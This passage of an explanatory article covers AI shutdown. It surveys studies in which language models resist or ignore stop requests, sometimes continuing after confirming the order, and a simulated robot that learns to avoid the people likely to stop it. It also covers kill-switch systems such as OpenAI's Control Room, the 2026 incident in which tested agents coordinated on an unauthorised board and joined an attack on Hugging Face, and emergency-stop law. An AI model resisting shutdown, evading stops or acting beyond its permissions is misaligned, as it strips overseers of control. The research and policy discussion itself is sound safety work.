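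On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The wording of the request also mattered. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop on SWE-chat, three times its average there. The measure is slightly too strict, because in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that Biyani and colleagues could classify, the model accepted the shutdown but chose the command for postponing it.

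These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because Palisade gave its models a chance to interfere with the shutdown. ShutdownMod records only the response to a request, and the program blocks any further work. A model that had persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. A model's reply also doesn't show whether its operator can stop it, since the operator can end the program from outside.

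### Competing explanations

Training on outcomes could explain why some models don't stop when told to. If unfinished attempts score 0, the model learns to do whatever gets the task finished, and it may keep doing that after an instruction to stop. This can happen even if the model was never interrupted during training. Interruptions would strengthen the effect if they scored 0 and the model had some way to avoid them.

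Some results fit this explanation. Resistance disappeared in Google DeepMind's test when the shutdown came after the task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where responses more often mentioned that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent over the course of a recording, mainly because the model treated the request as suspicious less often.

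Some older evidence also suggests that training matters. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues. In questionnaires, models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. But the questionnaires measured answers rather than actions, and rewarding a model for answers that people like is quite different from rewarding it for finished tasks.

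The researchers at Google DeepMind favour the simpler explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. The model was instructed to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without being told which instruction took priority. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. When the instructions specified which took priority, it always complied.

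In the comments on their post, one reader objected that the model might still have a tendency to avoid shutdown, but follow explicit instructions because it gives them more weight. The reader expected longer training on long tasks to strengthen this tendency, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful means to an end. A reply argued that the results could be explained by the model avoiding shutdown because it would prevent the current task, but didn't rule out that training had also made the model avoid shutdown in general.

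I think that getting a model to allow shutdown by instructing it to doesn't show why it resisted without the instruction. Both explanations predict that a model will resist when a shutdown conflicts with its task and comply when the instructions clearly put shutdown first. Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behavior less fully, because the model still resisted in two-thirds of cases after the instructions addressed the conflict. It also explains less fully the ShutdownMod responses in which a model confirmed a plain order to stop and then continued.

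A third possibility is imitation. Language models first learn from text that includes stories in which machines fight to stay switched on, and a test could prompt a model to continue such a story. If so, threatening to wipe and replace the model should make resistance more likely. The threat made no difference in Google DeepMind's test, but the instructions already gave shutdown priority, so this is only weak evidence against imitation.

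Finally, the model may treat the test as a puzzle and work around the shutdown because it thinks its instructions call for that. The researchers at Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro again to classify the agent's reasoning in the episodes where it didn't comply, and checked a sample of the classifications by hand. In 33 per cent of those episodes, the agent considered in its reasoning the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Failures were rarer after an advance warning, but the agent considered this possibility in 89 per cent of them.

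The SWE-chat results suggest that the artificiality of tests doesn't fully explain the failures to comply. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), while transcripts from both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek still sometimes failed to comply on SWE-chat. But the two models' estimates don't measure what the tested models recognised.

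None of these studies varies interruptions during training, so none can isolate their effect. An experiment that did would train several copies of the same model on the same tasks. One copy would never be interrupted. The others would be interrupted in the same pattern, but their interrupted attempts would be treated differently: scored as 0, excluded, or given the score of a copy that continued. The researchers would then give every model the same chance to prevent a shutdown. If only the model trained with scores of 0 took it, the scoring of interruptions would be the likely cause. If all the models took it equally often, the cause would have to be something else, such as the reward for finishing or the text used in the original training. Cullen and colleagues' training for indifference to episode length comes close, but it changes the reward for different lengths instead of the treatment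 of interruptions.

### Ordinary interruptions

Most interruptions of language models happen for reasons unrelated to shutdown, such as a user wanting a quick answer or noticing a mistake in the original question. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, handle such interruptions. The researchers interrupted the working at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its normal length, on mathematics and programming problems.

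When a model was forced to answer at once, its accuracy was usually higher the later the interruption came. But on hard problems, an early interruption could make the final answer up to ten times longer, because the model continued its reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, it sometimes did this in the program's comments. When the model was only asked to hurry, it sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 30 per cent on the harder tasks.

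New information caused the largest losses, up to 60 per cent when it came late. Models often treated the correction as doubtful and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence, written as if by the model, that confirmed the correction solved this on the easier mathematics problems, but only partly on harder ones.

These failures don't show that the models had learned to avoid interruptions, because the models had no way to prevent them, and continuing to reason inside an answer may simply be a habit from training. Wu and colleagues leave training against these failures to future work, but suggest simulating interruptions during training while rewarding correct answers and penalising the three kinds of failure. If the interruptions came at random points, the model couldn't learn to avoid them, and training should mainly affect what it does after them.

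The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a 2026 Anthropic study of how often people interrupt its coding agent, Claude Code, in everyday use. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9 per cent. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one interruption with a new user and 61 per cent with an experienced one.

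According to Anthropic, the rate is higher for experienced users because they tend to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, while new users tend to approve each step in advance. New users let the agent work without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The higher rate doesn't mean that the agent works worse for experienced users.

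People also interrupt for different reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7 per cent they already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

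The Decoder's article doesn't cover whether Anthropic trains its models on these interruptions. If a developer did, scoring every interrupted turn as a failure would penalise the agent for some turns in which it had already given the user enough. It would also reward the agent for finishing before the user had time to react, or for making its mistakes harder to notice. Excluding the interrupted turns from training would remove many of the turns in which the agent had gone wrong, as in the example of the rewritten program.

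The user's next message is often more informative than the interruption itself. *SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the recorded sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, gives the example of a user who asked an agent to update a README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a method for simulating the users of coding agents from such recordings, counts an interruption as a form of pushback, alongside corrections, rejections and changes of direction. A developer who separated interruptions from corrections could train the agent on the correction, which in this example is that it should have edited the README, and give the interruption no score.

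## Emergency stops in machines, robots and AI systems

An emergency stop is a manually operated safety function that halts a machine independently of its normal controller. Engineers developed it for machines that don't learn, and they assumed the controller might be faulty. Three international standards cover most of the design. ISO 13850 specifies what an emergency stop must do, IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, and ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety circuits.

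### From the button to the motors

The usual emergency stop is a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Pressing it mechanically forces two electrical contacts open, even if one has welded shut, and the button latches in the pressed position. Current flows through both contacts while the machine runs, and interrupting it stops the machine. A cut wire or loose plug therefore also stops the machine, instead of leaving it with a button that doesn't work.

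A safety relay monitors both contacts. When either opens, the relay switches off two contactors, heavy switches wired one after the other in the motors' power supply. If one contactor sticks, the other still cuts the power. The relay allows a restart only after detecting that both contactors opened. Many newer machines keep the motor drive connected to the mains and block the signals it needs to turn the motor, a function called safe torque off. In either design, the stop signal doesn't pass through the program that decides how the machine moves.

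ISO 13850 gives the emergency stop priority over all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it by hand at the button that triggered it. The reset must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. Otherwise, releasing the button could set the machine moving while someone was still reaching into it.

The standard also rules out using an emergency stop in place of guards, such as fences and light curtains (rows of light beams that stop the machine when someone interrupts a beam). An emergency stop helps only if a person notices the danger and presses the button in time. If a robot arm moves at 2 metres a second and the person takes one second to react, the arm travels 2 metres before it begins to brake.

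### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | A slow conveyor belt that friction halts almost immediately |
| 1 | Stays on for braking, then goes off | A heavy grinding wheel that would otherwise keep spinning |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | A machine tool that holds its position between cuts |

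An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a fault could set them moving again.

Braking a machine under power is sometimes safer than cutting the power at once. Suppose a grinding wheel turns 50 times a second, coasts for two minutes without power and takes five seconds to stop under powered braking. If it slows evenly, it turns another 3,000 times in a category 0 stop and another 125 times in a category 1 stop. But the category 1 stop needs the drive to keep working for those five seconds, so designers can add a timer that cuts the power afterwards, whether or not the wheel has stopped.

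### How reliable the circuit has to be

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. It grades them mainly by the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to act. The last column converts the upper limit of each level's range into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
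|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

ISO 13850 requires at least performance level c for an emergency stop. Designers choose a higher level if an injury would be severe, people are often near the hazard, or they would have little chance to get away. The level a circuit achieves depends on its failure rate, its structure and its ability to detect its own faults.

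Engineers can calculate these figures because they know how often relays and contactors fail. They have no comparable data on how often a trained neural network will respond correctly to a stop signal, which is a good reason to keep learned software out of the circuit.

### Stopping a robot

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, distinguishes emergency stops from protective stops. A protective stop is usually automatic, for example when someone opens a gate or walks through a light curtain. It may happen many times in a shift, and some installations let the robot resume by itself once the person has left. It can also leave the motors powered, as long as a safety circuit checks that the robot stays still. The 2025 revision gives more detailed reliability requirements for safety functions and includes rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which used to be in a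 separate document.

A mobile robot can't trail a cable to a button on the wall, so a remote stop button has to be wireless. The button sends the robot a steady stream of messages until someone presses it, and the robot halts when the messages stop arriving. A robot moving at 2 metres a second can travel another metre before braking if it waits half a second before treating the connection as lost. A shorter wait reduces this distance, but radio interference then stops the robot more often. Someone could also grab a remote control that has lost its connection, so ISO 13850 requires measures to prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons. One solution is a button that lights up red only while it is connected.

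Cutting the power is unsafe for a walking robot that balances by constantly adjusting its motors, because the robot will fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A four-legged robot might only sink onto its belly, but on a staircase it could tumble onto someone below.

A category 1 stop would let the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. But the stop would depend on the balancing software for a few seconds, and in many walking robots that software is a learned policy. Designers can reduce this dependence with a separate, fixed program for kneeling and a timer that cuts the power whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. These measures may not help if the robot is already falling, so people also need to stay out of its reach. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO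 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively.

Chemical plants also have to shut down in a safe order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may stop what and on what evidence, uses them as its model of a sequenced shutdown. Its model of the simplest kind of shutdown is the escalator, where the danger is visible and anyone may press the button.

### What the stop does to a robot that is learning

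An emergency stop cuts power to the motors, but the computer that trains the robot usually stays on. If the computer logs 50 steps a second and someone takes 30 seconds to reset the stop, the log gains 1,500 steps in which nothing moved. If the log also records the commands the program was still sending, the robot learns that commands to move have no effect there.

Correctly recording all 1,500 steps of the wait as standing still protects Q-learning, but not ordinary Sarsa or other methods that learn the value of what the robot actually did. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, rewards after the wait count for about 0.0000003 of their original value, so for these methods the wait has almost the same effect as recording the stop as a termination.

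The moments before standstill are also awkward to record. In a category 0 stop, friction and mechanical brakes slow the arm, and the robot may have no action that produces the same movement. In that case, the 2016 theory doesn't strictly cover the stop. The simplest solution is to record a truncation at the last step before the button is pressed, leave out everything up to the restart and begin a new episode. This also handles cases where someone moves the arm by hand during the stop.

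For this, the training program has to detect when a stop begins and ends. The safety relay can send it a status signal, but the connection should be one-way. If the program could send signals to the relay, a bug or a behavior the robot had learned could interfere with the stop.

A wireless robot can pick up a further bias if its radio connection keeps failing in one corner of a warehouse, because it will stop there each time. An on-policy learner will start to avoid the corner, just as it would avoid a place where a supervisor often presses the stop button. Labelling each stop with its cause would let designers treat stops triggered by lost connections, light curtains and button presses differently in training.

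### Does an independent stop make safe interruptibility unnecessary?

An emergency stop that bypasses the controller cuts the power regardless of what the controller has learned. An engineer might therefore object that safe interruptibility addresses a problem industry solved long ago. The objection is correct for everything between the button and the motors, and a machine with a fixed program needs nothing more.

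But a person still has to press the emergency stop button, and a learning agent can change who presses it, where and how often. People can fail to use a stop even when the machine has no influence over them. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button next to them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

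A learning machine can make such failures more likely. In the two-car example, Adam's brake worked, but Bob's car had learned to follow so closely that Adam was afraid to brake. A robot can also learn which people rarely stop it. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for a fast trip through a work area and 0.9 for a slow trip around it, and each emergency stop reduces its total reward by 3 because of lost deliveries.

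| Shift | Fast trips that people stop | Fast trip earns | Slow trip earns | Learned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 in 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Slow |
| Night | 1 in 50 | 0.94 | 0.9 | Fast |

If the robot makes 100 trips a shift and always takes the fast route, people stop it 12 times a day. After it has learned to avoid stops, they stop it twice a day. The button still works every time someone presses it, but the robot now takes the fast route only at night, when people are least likely to press it. With Q-learning and a correct log, the robot would prefer the fast route on both shifts, so the day workers would still see the problem and could change the reward.

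The evidence for this reply comes from theory and simple simulations, not factory robots. An independent stop circuit also still limits the damage, because a robot that can't reach the circuit can only influence the people around it or their access to the button, for instance by leaving boxes in front of the button. If designers switch off learning before they install the robot, it can't adapt to the people in its new workplace, but it keeps any habits of avoiding stops that it learned in training.

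Safe interruptibility cannot replace an emergency stop, because Orseau and Armstrong's agents sometimes ignore the interruption signal. A robot could use their scheme for ordinary corrections and a separate circuit for emergencies. Emergency stops would probably be rare enough that the robot would lose little experience, unless they always happen in the same place.

### Stop systems for AI agents

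A software-only AI agent has no motors, so a stop has to cut off something else, such as the model's output, its tools or its network access. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that cuts off output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

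- A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case.
- The job attaches this ID to every request for model output.
- Before the inference engine, the software that runs the model, answers a request, it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
- If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine produces no more output for it.

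The delay comes from cached authorisations, which help the system handle the volume of requests. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying it is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines deny all requests until it works again, much as a broken wire triggers an industrial stop. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on the most advanced models and was to cover the rest within days.

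*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs and often change it. The engines share a small number of standard code paths. Control Room therefore works even if the job's own code is faulty, which gives it some of the independence of an industrial stop. But it covers only research. The systems that serve OpenAI's customers have their own means of taking models down.

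Control Room stops further output, but it can't undo what an agent has already done. The job's code also keeps running, so a program the agent had already launched could presumably finish. In an example from Gulf News, an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it has gone through.

The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to stop the job. OpenAI expects its teams to pause flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If 1,200 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 8,400 actions in 35 seconds and 432,000 in half an hour. Faster decisions would therefore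 reduce the damage far more than removing the 35-second delay. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has stopped jobs.

Some of the jobs Control Room stops are training runs. As with other interrupted attempts, scoring the unfinished attempts in these runs as 0 and later training the model on them would teach it to avoid whatever triggered the stop, including detection.

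Control Room is still software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that kill switches should be built into hardware, because software safety measures assume that people can pull the plug. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports his proposals, which include kill switches in the computer clusters that run AI. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a simpler measure, in which businesses give agents login credentials that expire. An agent loses its access unless someone renews it, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

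According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to act outside the agent's own program, by restricting network access and cutting the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The centre also recommended giving agents access only to what their tasks require. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work.

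### Legal duties to provide a stop

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires machines to have an emergency stop unless they are hand-held or a stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Machines whose behaviour changes through learning must not act outside their defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. A supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. A machine could meet all of these requirements and still learn to avoid being stopped.

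Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Perez objects that the article doesn't specify who may press the button and when, or what counts as a safe state. A safe state is as difficult to define for software as for a walking robot. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable.

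Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. ISO 13850 has long had rules for when a single machine may resume operation.

He also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means for agentic systems, and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. The classification depends on what the reports mention, but it suggests that requiring a built-in stop would help most with agents.

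The United States has no federal law of this kind. California's legislature passed a bill that required a "full shutdown" capability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create powers to stop AI systems, but Congress had passed neither by late November 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries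 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about audits, risk plans and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

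Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover such an attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.
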